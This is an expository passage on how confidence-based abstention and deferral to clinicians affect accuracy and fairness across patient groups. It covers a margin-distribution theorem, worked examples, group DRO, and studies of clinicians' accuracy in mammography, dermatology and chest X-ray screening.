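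The model abstains if its confidence is below a threshold $\tau$. It keeps the cases with margins of at least $\tau$, which it gets right, and those with margins of $-\tau$ or less, which it gets wrong. Let $F(m)$ be the share of a group's cases with a margin of $m$ or less. The group's selective accuracy, meaning its accuracy on kept cases, is then:

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

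The denominator is the group's coverage. At $\tau = 0$ the model keeps every case, and $A(0)$ is its ordinary accuracy.

Raising the threshold slightly removes some correct predictions just above $\tau$ and some errors just below $-\tau$. Selective accuracy rises if this removes a larger fraction of the remaining errors than of the remaining correct predictions. If $f$ is the density of the margins, the condition is:

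$$\frac{f(-\tau)}{F(-\tau)} \;\ge\; \frac{f(\tau)}{1 - F(\tau)}$$

### Why 50% is the dividing line

The main theorem covers margins that are symmetric around their mean and left-log-concave (the logarithm of $F$ is concave up to the mean). Gaussian and uniform distributions meet both conditions, as does an equal mixture of two Gaussians of the same width. For a group with such margins, selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if the group's accuracy before any abstention is at least 50%, and never increases if that accuracy is below 50%.

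When accuracy is above 50%, the centre of the distribution lies to the right of zero, so $-\tau$ is further from the centre than $\tau$. Left-log-concavity implies that the further a cutoff is into a tail, the larger the fraction of cases beyond it that lie close to it. A small rise in the threshold therefore removes a larger fraction of the errors than of the correct predictions. When accuracy is below 50%, the centre lies to the left of zero and the correct predictions are in the thin tail, so the same rise removes a larger fraction of them than of the errors.

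Real margin distributions are often skewed. Jones and colleagues prove that if accuracy rises with the threshold for a symmetric distribution, it also rises when that distribution is skewed towards confident correct predictions. Their guarantee does not cover a group whose accuracy starts above 50% but whose distribution has a long tail of confident errors.

When margins are asymmetric, deferring on low confidence can also raise accuracy for a group that starts below 50%. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on gastrointestinal images after a shift in resolution. When the model kept every case, it detected 46.1% of abnormalities. When it kept only the most confident quarter of cases, it detected 61.1% of the abnormalities in that quarter. This increase could not have happened if the margins had been symmetric and left-log-concave.

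### Three groups under one threshold

Suppose three groups have Gaussian margins with a standard deviation of 1 but different means, and the model abstains when its confidence is below 1.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Accuracy with every case kept | 93.3% | 69.1% | 40.1% |
| Coverage at threshold 1 | 70% | 38% | 33% |
| Accuracy on kept cases | 99.1% | 82.2% | 31.8% |
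| Share of the model's errors that the threshold catches | 91% | 78% | 62% |

In group B, 30.85% of cases have a margin above 1 and 6.68% have a margin below −1. Coverage is the sum, 37.53%, and accuracy on kept cases is 30.85 divided by 37.53, or 82.2%. Deferral raises accuracy on kept cases in groups A and B, where accuracy starts above 50%, but lowers it in group C, where it starts below 50%.

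The threshold narrowed the accuracy gap between groups A and B from 24 points to 17, but it increased the ratio between their error rates. Group B's error rate was less than five times group A's before abstention, and it is 20 times group A's on the kept cases.

The same confidence score also corresponds to different accuracy in each of the three groups. When the model gives a prediction a probability of 88%, it is right about 95% of the time in group A, 73% in group B and 38% in group C. In group C, accuracy falls as confidence rises, to 27% at a stated probability of 98%.

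### What happened on five datasets

Jones and colleagues chose tasks in which models tend to learn a shortcut, a feature that usually appears with the right answer but isn't part of it. They formed a group for each combination of answer and feature.

| Dataset | Task | Group with the lowest accuracy | Accuracy in that group as the model abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs of celebrities | Blond men | Falls |
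| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird in photographs | Waterbirds on land backgrounds | Rises and falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on chest X-rays | Patients with fluid but no support device | Rises and falls |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of online comments | Toxic comments that mention Christianity | Rises and falls |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Unrelated pairs with words such as "never" | Rises slowly |

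CelebA fits the theorem most closely, because the model was right about fewer than half of the blond men and its accuracy on them fell as it abstained more. On MultiNLI, when the model abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group.

The chest X-ray task is the only medical one. Doctors often treat pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, with a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray suggests that somebody has already found an effusion. A model that relies on drains and other support devices will miss effusions in patients without these devices. These patients matter most clinically because they may be undiagnosed and untreated.

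The researchers strengthened this shortcut beyond its level in the original CheXpert data. They sampled the training images so that in 90% of them a device and an effusion were either both present or both absent. Of the 112,100 images, 5,467 showed an effusion without a device. The model was right about more than half of the patients in this group, but its errors included a long tail of confident ones, and accuracy for the group first rose and then fell as coverage dropped. The experiment shows that a shortcut can undermine abstention on real X-rays, but because the sampling was altered, it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a hospital's own data.

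These tests used the model's output probabilities as its confidence. Jones and colleagues repeated them with Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much a prediction varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. The pattern was similar but slightly worse.

### A fair comparison for abstention

Even where the worst group improved, other groups usually improved more. To measure this, Jones and colleagues built a group-agnostic reference that keeps as many correct predictions and as many errors as the real classifier does at each threshold, but picks them at random, regardless of group. On average, the reference abstains on the same fraction of errors in every group and the same fraction of correct predictions in every group, which is equalized odds applied to the decision to abstain.

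If groups A and B in the example are the same size, the reference would reach 97.8% accuracy on kept cases in group A and 87.6% in group B. The real threshold reaches 99.1% and 82.2%, so it favours group A. On all five datasets, the real classifiers did much worse than the reference in the worst group. Nobody could use the reference in practice, because it requires knowing which predictions are right.

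Jones and colleagues also show why matching it is hard. Suppose both groups start above 50%. For the worse group B to do at least as well as the reference at every threshold, it must satisfy:

$$\frac{f_B(0)}{1 - A_B(0)} \;\ge\; \frac{f_A(0)}{1 - A_A(0)}$$

Each side of the condition is the ratio of the density of borderline cases to the group's error rate. The model abstains on borderline cases first, so a group with more errors needs more borderline cases to benefit equally. In the example, the ratio is 1.14 for group B and 1.94 for group A, so the condition fails. If two groups' margin distributions have the same log-concave shape and differ only by a shift, the worse group does no better than the reference at any threshold. The X-ray margins roughly fit this pattern. In simulations with Gaussian margins, the worse group did worse than the reference for most means and spreads, mainly except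 when its margins were less spread out.

### From shortcuts to demographic groups

Most of the groups in these experiments are not demographic, and even blond men are defined by hair colour as well as sex. This affects how the 50% line applies to patients. Everyone in the worst X-ray group has an effusion, so the group's accuracy is its detection rate. A demographic group such as women includes both sick and healthy patients, and a usable model will classify most of them correctly. But the model may still miss more than half of the women who have the disease, and abstention could then make detection worse among the women whose cases are not deferred.

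This pattern appears in income data. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict who has a high income, then had each abstain on the roughly 20% of people whose predictions it was least confident about. The table gives false negative rates for two of the models, meaning the share of high earners that each model wrongly classed as low earners.

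| | Random forest, everyone | Random forest, 80% kept | XGBoost, everyone | XGBoost, 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 33% | 26% | 29% | 20% |
| White women | 57% | 54% | 57% | 62% |
| Black men | 57% | 61% | 57% | 65% |
| Black women | 60% | 67% | 62% | 80% |

Overall accuracy rose in both models, from 78% to 83% and from 81% to 87%. Results improved in all three models for White men, most of whose high earners the models had correctly classified from the start. Results worsened in all three for Black men and Black women, most of whose high earners the models had missed. The estimates for Black people have standard errors of about 7 to 12 points, so a single change such as 57% to 61% means little, but the direction is consistent. Results improved for women of other races even though the models had missed most of their high earners too, but the standard errors for this group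 exceed 20 points.

In every group, the models' accuracy on low earners was well above 50% before abstention, and abstention reduced errors about them. In a second dataset, on reoffending, the models recognised most of the people who did not reoffend in each race group before abstention, and abstention lowered the false negative rate in every group. Both findings fit the theorem, but neither dataset is medical, and nobody decided the cases on which the models abstained.

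Lenders and colleagues propose a classifier that also abstains when a prediction looks unfair. It searches for subgroups that the model treats worse than others, such as Black women in their thirties who work in management, and then compares each person with similar white men. If a prediction looks unfair, the classifier sends the case to a human with an explanation when the model is confident, and reverses the prediction when the model is unsure. With the random forest, the false negative rate for Black women fell to 49%, but the rate for white men was 37%, higher than with no abstention, so the gap narrowed partly because results for white men got worse.

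Something similar could happen with chest X-rays if models score some race groups higher overall, which would fit the results of Lotfinia and colleagues. In a higher-scoring group, sick patients will tend to have larger margins and healthy patients smaller ones. A confidence threshold might then work well for the group's sick patients and poorly for its healthy ones, and an audit that combined them would miss this.

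### Repairing the model before it abstains

Abstention tends to favour groups that already do well, so Jones and colleagues tried making the groups more equal first. They used group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$L_{\text{DRO}} = \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell \mid g\right]$$

Standard training minimises the average loss over everyone, so a small group has little influence on it. Group DRO applies the maximin idea by minimising the average loss of whichever group has the highest, however small that group is.

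The models trained this way had much smaller accuracy gaps between groups before abstention. As they abstained more, accuracy in the worst group rose consistently on all five datasets. It rose at about the same pace as the group-agnostic reference, with small shortfalls on the bird and X-ray tasks. Equal accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this improvement, because two groups can have the same accuracy but differently shaped margin distributions. In these experiments, the groups' margin distributions also became more alike.

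Two other MultiNLI groups lost accuracy once the model kept only about a fifth of all cases. Jones and colleagues found that 17 of the 20 cases with the most confident predictions in those groups were mislabeled in the dataset, so many of the predictions counted as errors may have been correct.

Group DRO requires a group label for each training case, but not for new patients. For the X-ray task, somebody has to record which training images show a support device. Labels for race or sex would not identify the patients whose effusions the model misses.

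Another approach corrects the measure of uncertainty. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses, large enough to include the true one at a chosen rate. The sets may achieve that rate on average but not for some groups. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to photographs of skin lesions, adjusting it to equalize the rate across skin tones. A system that deferred patients with large sets might then treat uncertainty more consistently across groups, but a large set would not show whether a clinician could do better.

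### Adding the clinician

Unlike selective accuracy, system error counts the patients on whom the model abstains. If a clinician gets 90% of the deferred cases right in every group of the Gaussian example, a tenth of each group's deferred cases are errors. In group A, the model keeps and gets wrong 0.6% of cases and defers 30.2%, so the system error is 0.6% plus a tenth of 30.2%, or 3.6%. Group B's is 6.7% plus a tenth of 62.5%, or 12.9%.

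| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's error with every case kept | 6.7% | 30.9% | 59.9% |
| Deferral rate | 30% | 62% | 67% |
| System error with the clinician | 3.6% | 12.9% | 29.3% |

The gap between A and B shrinks from 24 points to 9, because group B has more errors to correct and the system defers more of its patients to the clinician. Deferral halves even group C's error rate, although the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps in that group falls from 40.1% to 31.8%. A drop in selective accuracy therefore doesn't show that deferral harmed a group.

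The result depends on the clinician's accuracy. The physicians in Farzaneh and colleagues' study were right about roughly 70% of the deferred X-rays. At that accuracy, deferring would still lower the system error for group B, where the model is less accurate, to 25.4%. It would raise group A's to 9.7%, because the model would have been right about 80% of the patients it deferred in that group. The gap between the groups could also widen if the clinician were less accurate for group B.

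Evidence that includes human decisions is rarer. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* used two sets of hospital records, with about 59,000 and 363,000 entries, to study a system that advises clinicians rather than deferring to them. The system hides a model's predictions when they seem unreliable. The clinicians' decisions came from the records, but the researchers simulated how often clinicians would accept the model's advice. When the model was better than the clinicians, hiding its poor predictions gave better results than the clinicians alone, and the results were no less fair.

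### Confident errors never reach the clinician

If the clinician in the example made no errors, system error would still be 0.6% in group A and 6.7% in group B. The model makes these errors with confidence above the threshold, so the clinician never sees them.

A higher threshold would catch more of these errors but would also send the clinician many more group A patients whom the model diagnoses correctly. The ideal deferral rule compares the model's real chance of being right with the clinician's. If the clinician is right 90% of the time, that rule would defer about 95% of group B, reducing its system error to 9.9%, and everyone in group C, reducing its error to 10%. It would defer only 21% of group A, whose error would be 3.4%. So the findings on selective classification apply to rules that rely on the model's confidence. Learning to defer can do better if its training data show where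 the model is confidently wrong and the X-rays contain something that identifies those cases. This might work for patients with an effusion and no device, since the absence of a device is visible, but the rule would have few examples to learn from if the group is small.

Confident errors also appear in clinical data without a deliberately strengthened shortcut. In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained models to recognise malignant skin lesions in images from 18 sources and tested them on 5,920 images. Their most reliable method, which combines several networks, had an error rate of 7.4% on all the test images and 2.5% after the most uncertain 20% were deferred. The deferred cases contained nearly three-quarters of the errors, and the model was wrong on roughly 27% of them. No clinician reviewed these cases, so the study doesn't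 show whether a dermatologist would have done better.

The models were generally more uncertain about harder images, with difficulty measured by how many of the other models got an image wrong. But on the images that all the others got wrong, uncertainty fell, and the models were confidently mistaken. A different way of measuring uncertainty would probably not solve this, since five methods largely agreed on which images were hard, although all five used the same underlying network. Koole and colleagues also noticed that the benign images on which the models were most confident nearly always contained a measurement marker that a clinician had placed beside the lesion, but they did not measure the marker's effect. If the models associate the marker with benign lesions, they could confidently miss a cancer in a lesion that a clinician had thought worth measuring.

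*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found a similar problem in intensive care data, where models were often highly confident in wrong answers and unsure of correct ones, especially for rare conditions.

The skin-lesion study can't show whether deferral works equally well for people with darker skin. Only about 15% of the images had a label for skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The test set included at least 100 images of each type, but only three to six malignant lesions for types IV and V and practically none for type VI. The models' uncertainty was lower for darker skin, so a threshold would probably defer fewer of those patients. Koole and colleagues attribute the lower uncertainty to the shortage of malignant images, and warn against reading it as a sign of equal performance.

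### Unequal deferral from an equal threshold

One threshold can also distribute clinicians' attention unevenly, as it does between groups A and B in the Gaussian example. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based abstention affects small subgroups unequally and that researchers usually check only broad ones. Uneven abstention can also have causes unrelated to disease. In the skin-lesion study, images from one Australian hospital had a white background, while the other sources used black, and they had the highest uncertainty and lowest accuracy of any source. When the researchers replaced the white background with black in 16 images, uncertainty about malignancy fell with all five methods, although 16 images are too few to settle the cause.

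Sargeant and colleagues argue that unequal abstention could be indirect discrimination in British law, but they think it is unlikely to be direct discrimination. To find direct discrimination, British courts have generally required a very close match between the criterion and the protected characteristic. A model's uncertainty depends on many things, including data quality and model fit, so it is a poor proxy for race or sex.

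They also question whether human review is worthwhile, since withholding an uncertain prediction discards information that might have helped the person deciding. They cite evidence from lending that most human overrides of a model are no better than random or favour already advantaged applicants. They would prefer to show the prediction with a warning, though they accept that a biased reviewer could respond by overruling a favourable prediction. None of this evidence comes from medicine, where a clinician can order another test. But it challenges the assumption, behind the 12.9% figure for group B, that the clinician is equally accurate for every group.

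## How clinicians' own errors change the result

The deferral loss and the Gaussian example both assume that changing the deferral rule doesn't change how the clinician would read a given X-ray. Simulated clinicians, such as the biased ones Madras and colleagues built, meet this assumption because the experimenter sets their error rates in advance.

The clinician's error rate on a group's deferred patients, $b_g$, could depend on the deferral rule. Clinicians who read only deferred cases see a different mix of patients from those who read everything, and may start to judge them differently. Knowing that the model deferred a case could also affect their judgment. Clinicians may also be less accurate for some groups under any rule.

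### Which cases reach the clinician

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) measured how deferral changes the mix of cases in *Too Much of the Same*. They applied three deferral methods to chest X-rays labelled for pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which appeared in only 3.21% of the training images. The first method defers when the model's confidence is low. The second compares the model's confidence with a prediction of the human's errors. The third, from Mozannar and colleagues, trains the model and the deferral rule together.

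At 90% coverage, the three methods deferred 48.3%, 46% and 38.1% of the pneumothorax cases, respectively. A rule that ignored disease would have deferred about 10%. The methods probably deferred more because a model trained on few examples of a disease is seldom confident about it.

Most of the deferred X-rays would show no pneumothorax. If pneumothorax is as rare in the test images as in the training images, it makes up roughly 12% to 16% of the deferred ones. A radiologist who reads only deferred X-rays would see it four or five times as often as one who reads all of the X-rays.

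Pesenti and colleagues got more extreme results when they progressively removed one class's training images from a set of galaxy photographs to make it rare. That class's share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% with two of the methods, and to 67% with the third. These tests show only what the methods defer, because nobody decided the deferred cases.

### An experiment with galaxies

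The researchers then tested whether a lopsided set of cases changes people's judgement. They recruited members of the public online, excluded those who repeatedly left the page, and kept 226. Each participant sorted 150 galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth, without feedback. The instructions explained that an AI model had passed these images to a human instead of deciding alone.

Smooth galaxies made up 50% of the images shown to 73 participants, 90% of those shown to 72, and 10% of those shown to 81. The researchers drew the images from the same two pools in every condition, so the kinds of smooth galaxy stayed the same while their proportion changed.

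Participants did worse on whichever class was common. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 62% of the time when most galaxies were smooth, 72% when the set was balanced and 79% when smooth galaxies were rare, though the last two figures don't differ significantly. Their odds of classifying a non-smooth galaxy correctly were nearly twice as high in the balanced set as in the set where non-smooth galaxies were common.

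Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced set and 65% and 66% in the two lopsided ones. The main statistical test showed no overall effect of condition (p = 0.735), probably because it weights the two classes equally, so the loss on the common class and the gain on the rare one cancel out. A second model that left out class showed a difference between conditions (p = 0.007). The raw averages are closer to the accuracy a hospital would see, because most patients in a lopsided queue belong to the common class.

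Accuracy stayed about the same from the first 50 images to the last 50, so tiredness is an unlikely cause. Pesenti and colleagues consider two other explanations. The first is the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets, which researchers have found in airport security and mammography. It would lead to more errors on the rare class, but the opposite happened here. The second is the test-taker's effect, named after students who start to doubt their judgement when the same answer comes up several times in a row in a multiple-choice exam. Participants who expected a fairly even mix might have called some smooth galaxies non-smooth to restore the balance. Their answers fit this explanation, since they called fewer than two-thirds of the images smooth in the set that was 90% smooth.

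Pesenti and colleagues also looked at what happened when participants switched from one answer to the other. In the lopsided sets, but not in the balanced set, switches were more often wrong after a longer run of identical answers. This supports the test-taker's effect less than it appears to, because the same pattern could appear even if participants judged every image independently. In a mostly smooth set, long runs are usually runs of "smooth", and the switch that ends one is usually wrong because few galaxies are non-smooth. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and don't consider the explanation settled.

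Radiologists might react differently because they know that most diseases are rare, so a long run of healthy patients shouldn't surprise them. They may be more prone to the prevalence effect. In a queue where about 85% of X-rays show no pneumothorax, the test-taker's effect would harm healthy patients by causing more false alarms, while the prevalence effect would harm sick patients by causing more missed cases. Deferral might reduce the prevalence effect, because pneumothorax is less rare in the queue than among all patients.

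### From disease classes to patient groups

The galaxy experiment varied the mix of classes and had no demographic groups. It is evidence that human accuracy can depend on the deferral rule, but it does not show that this produces a gap between groups of patients. Such a gap could arise, for example, if the disease is more common in one group than in another.

Suppose 10% of group A and 2% of group B have a disease, and a rule defers 40% of sick patients and 9% of healthy ones in each group. The rule defers 12.1% of group A and 9.6% of group B. About a third of the deferred patients in group A are sick, compared with about a twelfth in group B.

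Suppose one clinician reads both groups in a single queue and is wrong about 20% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones. Their error rate on deferred patients is then 20% in both groups. Now suppose the mix of cases makes them more likely to diagnose the disease, so that they miss only 10% of the sick patients but wrongly diagnose 30% of the healthy ones. Their error rate becomes 23% in group A and 28% in group B, because a larger share of group B's deferred patients is healthy.

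The clinician in this example is equally accurate in both groups for sick patients and for healthy patients, so their decisions still satisfy equalized odds. That might change if the groups attended different clinics, because each clinic would have its own mix of deferred cases and its clinicians might adapt to it. Pesenti and colleagues tested neither situation. They suggest warning users that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, or designing the deferral method to account for how this affects human accuracy.

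### When clinicians know that a prediction is missing

Simulations of deferral usually use readings that clinicians made without AI and assume that the clinicians would make the same readings after a deferral. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

The clinicians treated simulated patients based on 45 real hospital cases of acute respiratory failure. Its common causes, with their standard treatments, are pneumonia (antibiotics), heart failure (diuretics) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (steroids). A patient can have any combination of these causes, so the clinicians decided whether to give each of the three treatments.

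Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions and 134 to see all but the harmful ones. The screen showed "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction. Before starting, clinicians in this second group had to confirm that the message gave no hint about whether the patient had the condition.

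The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so they could study clinicians' reactions without the mistakes a real deferral rule would add. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, nearly all of them wrong. The table shows the clinicians' results on those 28 decisions.

| | No AI | Harmful predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
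| Missed treatment, when the patient needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment, when the patient didn't | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back almost to its original level, but missed treatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Missed treatment rose significantly, from 31% to 42%, while the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant. Clinicians may therefore have been about as accurate overall as without AI while making different mistakes.

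All the clinicians first treated the patients without AI, so order or tiredness could explain part of the difference from that baseline. Random assignment protects only the comparison between the two AI versions from this problem. The experiment differs from full deferral because clinicians could still see the model's predictions about the patient's other possible conditions. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that those conditions came to mind more easily and so seemed more likely. Clinicians may also have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it wasn't such a sign. Only the second explanation would apply if the system deferred the whole case.

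In Farzaneh and colleagues' simulation, deferring some X-rays to physicians produced a small gain over the model alone. Even a modest loss of accuracy would have removed much of it. If knowing about the deferral had made the physicians seven points less accurate on those X-rays, about two-thirds of the gain would have disappeared.

Jabbour and colleagues compared types of clinician but not groups of patients. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used an AI tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers didn't test this difference for significance, and the clinicians who had used AI were also older and more often physicians.

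The extra missed treatments could still affect one group more than the other. Suppose a rule defers 20% of sick patients in group A and 50% in group B to the clinician. If the clinician's miss rate rose by 11 percentage points, the false negative rate would rise by 2.2 points in group A and 5.5 points in group B.

### Physicians' accuracy across skin tones

Without any AI, clinicians can also be less accurate for one patient group than for another. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) measured this with real physicians. The experiment tested advice rather than deferral. Physicians first diagnosed a photograph on their own, then saw a model's suggestion and decided whether to use it.

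The participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians from 39 countries. They could name up to three possible diseases for each photograph. Dermatologists named the correct disease 38% of the time and primary-care physicians 19%. Across all participants, accuracy was four percentage points lower for dark skin than for light skin. The gap was seven points among primary-care physicians who said that most or all of their patients were white.

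The model was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate across skin tones. On the eight main diseases in the experiment, its suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnosis from 27% to 36%, and that of primary-care physicians from 13% to 22%. But they also widened the gap in primary-care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin by five percentage points. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists. They suggest that primary-care physicians have more trouble judging the model's suggestions because these physicians know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin.

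A model that is fair on its own can therefore make its users less fair. This may not happen with deferral, where physicians see no suggestion, but the gap in their unaided accuracy between skin tones is directly relevant. Suppose a system deferred 30% of patients with each skin tone to physicians who were four points less accurate on dark skin. This alone would add 1.2 points to the gap in system error. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because a deferral rule would choose different cases from those in this experiment.

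The physicians also made a kind of deferral decision when they said whether they would refer the patient. Primary-care physicians were 4.4 points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist, which might partly make up for their own lower accuracy. The biopsy decisions are more worrying, because both dermatologists and primary-care physicians recommended biopsies less often for dark skin in cases of cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can be fatal. Dermatologists recommended them more often for dark skin in two common diseases that are not life-threatening.

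### Deferral tested on recorded readings

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested a deferral system called CoDoC on radiologists' readings from real screening programmes. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model without retraining it. It uses the model's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis for each past case to estimate how accurate the model and the clinician are at each score. It then defers to the clinician in the range of scores where the clinician does better. Users choose how much weight to give missed disease relative to false alarms.

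The British test set had 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a breast cancer diagnosis within 39 months. When CoDoC deferred to a single radiologist, the combination detected 72.6% of the cancers, compared with 62.7% for the radiologists alone and 64.9% for the model alone. Its specificity was slightly lower than that of either alone, but within the margin the researchers had set. Another version of CoDoC deferred to the usual British procedure, in which two people read each mammogram. This version reduced the number of women called back for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 without detecting fewer cancers.

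Whether deferral helps depends on the clinicians' errors. In a test on tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial models. The other two were much more accurate than the radiologists. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral rule based on those models' scores could have improved them much, even one fitted to the test data.

The researchers reported deferral and accuracy by age and breast density, but not by ethnicity. The model was significantly worse than the radiologist at clearing healthy women over 70. CoDoC had no information about age, but it deferred these women's cases more often and recovered much of the lost specificity, though it did not beat the radiologist for this group. Unequal deferral rates therefore helped older women compared with using the model alone.

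These results use real radiologists' judgements, but the radiologists made them during ordinary screening, where fewer than 2% of the women had cancer. If CoDoC were in use, radiologists would probably see a higher share of cancers among the women it referred to them, and would know that the system had selected these women. The experiments with galaxies and respiratory failure suggest that this could change the radiologists' accuracy. Dvijotham and colleagues accept that measuring the real benefit will take prospective studies, in which clinicians work with the system.

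### AI in breast screening programmes

Large studies of AI in routine screening now exist, though few let a model decide cases alone. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. It also alerted radiologists when they were about to clear an examination it had scored as highly suspicious. Two radiologists still read every examination, so coverage, the share of cases the AI decides alone, was zero. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and radiologists called back a similar share of women in both groups.

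Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and its tags influenced their choice. Some used it to read the examinations tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this.

Radiologists also spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Easier images may explain much of the difference, but faster reading could make radiologists more likely to miss a cancer that the AI had also missed. In the group read with AI, they found about 13 cancers per 100,000 examinations tagged normal, compared with about 23 per 100,000 examinations that the AI would have tagged normal in the group read without it. These figures are unadjusted and based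 on only 45 cancers. Radiologists using the AI also called back slightly more of the women whose examinations it had tagged normal, which suggests that they weren't simply accepting the tag.

*Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto), a news report on a prospective study from March 2026, describes a system closer to deferral. The AI excluded about two-thirds of examinations from human reading. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but the share of women called back rose by nearly as much. Radiologists may have called back more women because they expected more cancer among the examinations they received, but overall figures can't separate this from other causes.

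Verboom and colleagues tested another closely related system on past Dutch examinations, as AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes. When the AI was confident, it decided whether to call the woman back. Otherwise, two radiologists read the examination. According to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, radiologists still read 61.9% of examinations, and detection was comparable to having two radiologists read everything. The figures for both systems combine all women, so they don't show which groups lost human readings or had more errors.

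British studies give results by ethnicity for AI as a second reader, where a person still reads every examination and further human review settles disagreements with the AI. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared an AI system with the first human reader on past examinations of 115,973 women. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the human reader 43.7%, counting cancers found up to 39 months later. The researchers found no notable differences in how the two compared across age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density groups.

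*Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* covers 306,839 past examinations. Using AI as the second reader was at least as good as using two human readers, within the study's margin, in every group by age, breast density and ethnicity. This result is less certain for small groups. Among the 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, the share of cancers detected was 4.8 percentage points lower for the AI than for the human reader, with a confidence interval from 16 points lower to no difference. At the study's average rate, these women would have had only about 20 cancers between them.

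The table shows what the clinical studies reported by patient group.

| Study | Who decided | Deferral or triage rate by group | Accuracy or errors by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Real clinicians treating simulated patients | No | No |
| Groh and colleagues | Real physicians with AI advice | No deferral; referrals by skin tone | Skin tone |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | Model or radiologist, simulated from real readings | Age, breast density | Age, breast density |
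| Eisemann and colleagues | Radiologists in routine screening, with AI tags | No | Cancer detection and recall by age, breast density and screening round |
| Kelly and colleagues | AI and human readers, compared on past examinations | No deferral | Age, ethnicity, deprivation, breast density |
| *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* | AI as second reader, simulated from past examinations | No deferral | Age, breast density, ethnicity |

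None of the results by ethnicity come from a system that decided which women a radiologist would see. Even if accuracy were equal across ethnic groups, deferral could still produce a gap, because its results also depend on how often the AI and the radiologists miss the same cancers in each group. Kelly and colleagues have the kind of data needed to check this. They found that replacing one of two human readers with AI would have caught 231 cancers that the two humans missed, and missed 40 that the humans caught. They report these counts for all women together, but similar counts for the AI and a single reader, split by ethnic group, would show in which groups a deferral rule could correct errors.

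## Training a deferral rule with a fairness penalty

Developers who have a model's predictions, clinicians' readings and each patient's group for the same past cases can make fairness part of the training. Madras and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the deferral loss that grows with the difference in error rates between two groups, A and B:

$$L = L_{\text{defer}} + \alpha_{\text{fair}} \cdot \frac{|\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B| + |\text{FNR}_A - \text{FNR}_B|}{2}$$

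FPR and FNR are each group's false positive and false negative rates, so the penalty is zero only if the system satisfies equalized odds. The coefficient $\alpha_{\text{fair}}$ determines how much accuracy the system gives up for a smaller gap between groups. Both rates measure errors in final decisions, so training can narrow a gap by changing the model's predictions or by changing who decides.

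Suppose each group has 500 patients, 100 of them with the disease. The system misses 10 of these patients in group A and 20 in group B, and raises 40 false alarms in each group. System error is 11%. The false negative rates differ by 10 points and the false positive rates are equal, so the average gap is 5 points. If the loss is the system error and the penalty coefficient is 0.5, the total to minimise is 11 + 0.5 × 5 = 13.5.

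Detecting one more case in group B would lower the total to 13.15. But missing one more case in group A would also lower it, to 13.35, because the smaller gap outweighs the extra error, as it does for any coefficient above 0.2. If the system can't do better for group B, a penalty of this size favours levelling down.

Developers also can't predict from the coefficient how large the final gap will be, so they have to train the system with many coefficients and measure the gap each time.

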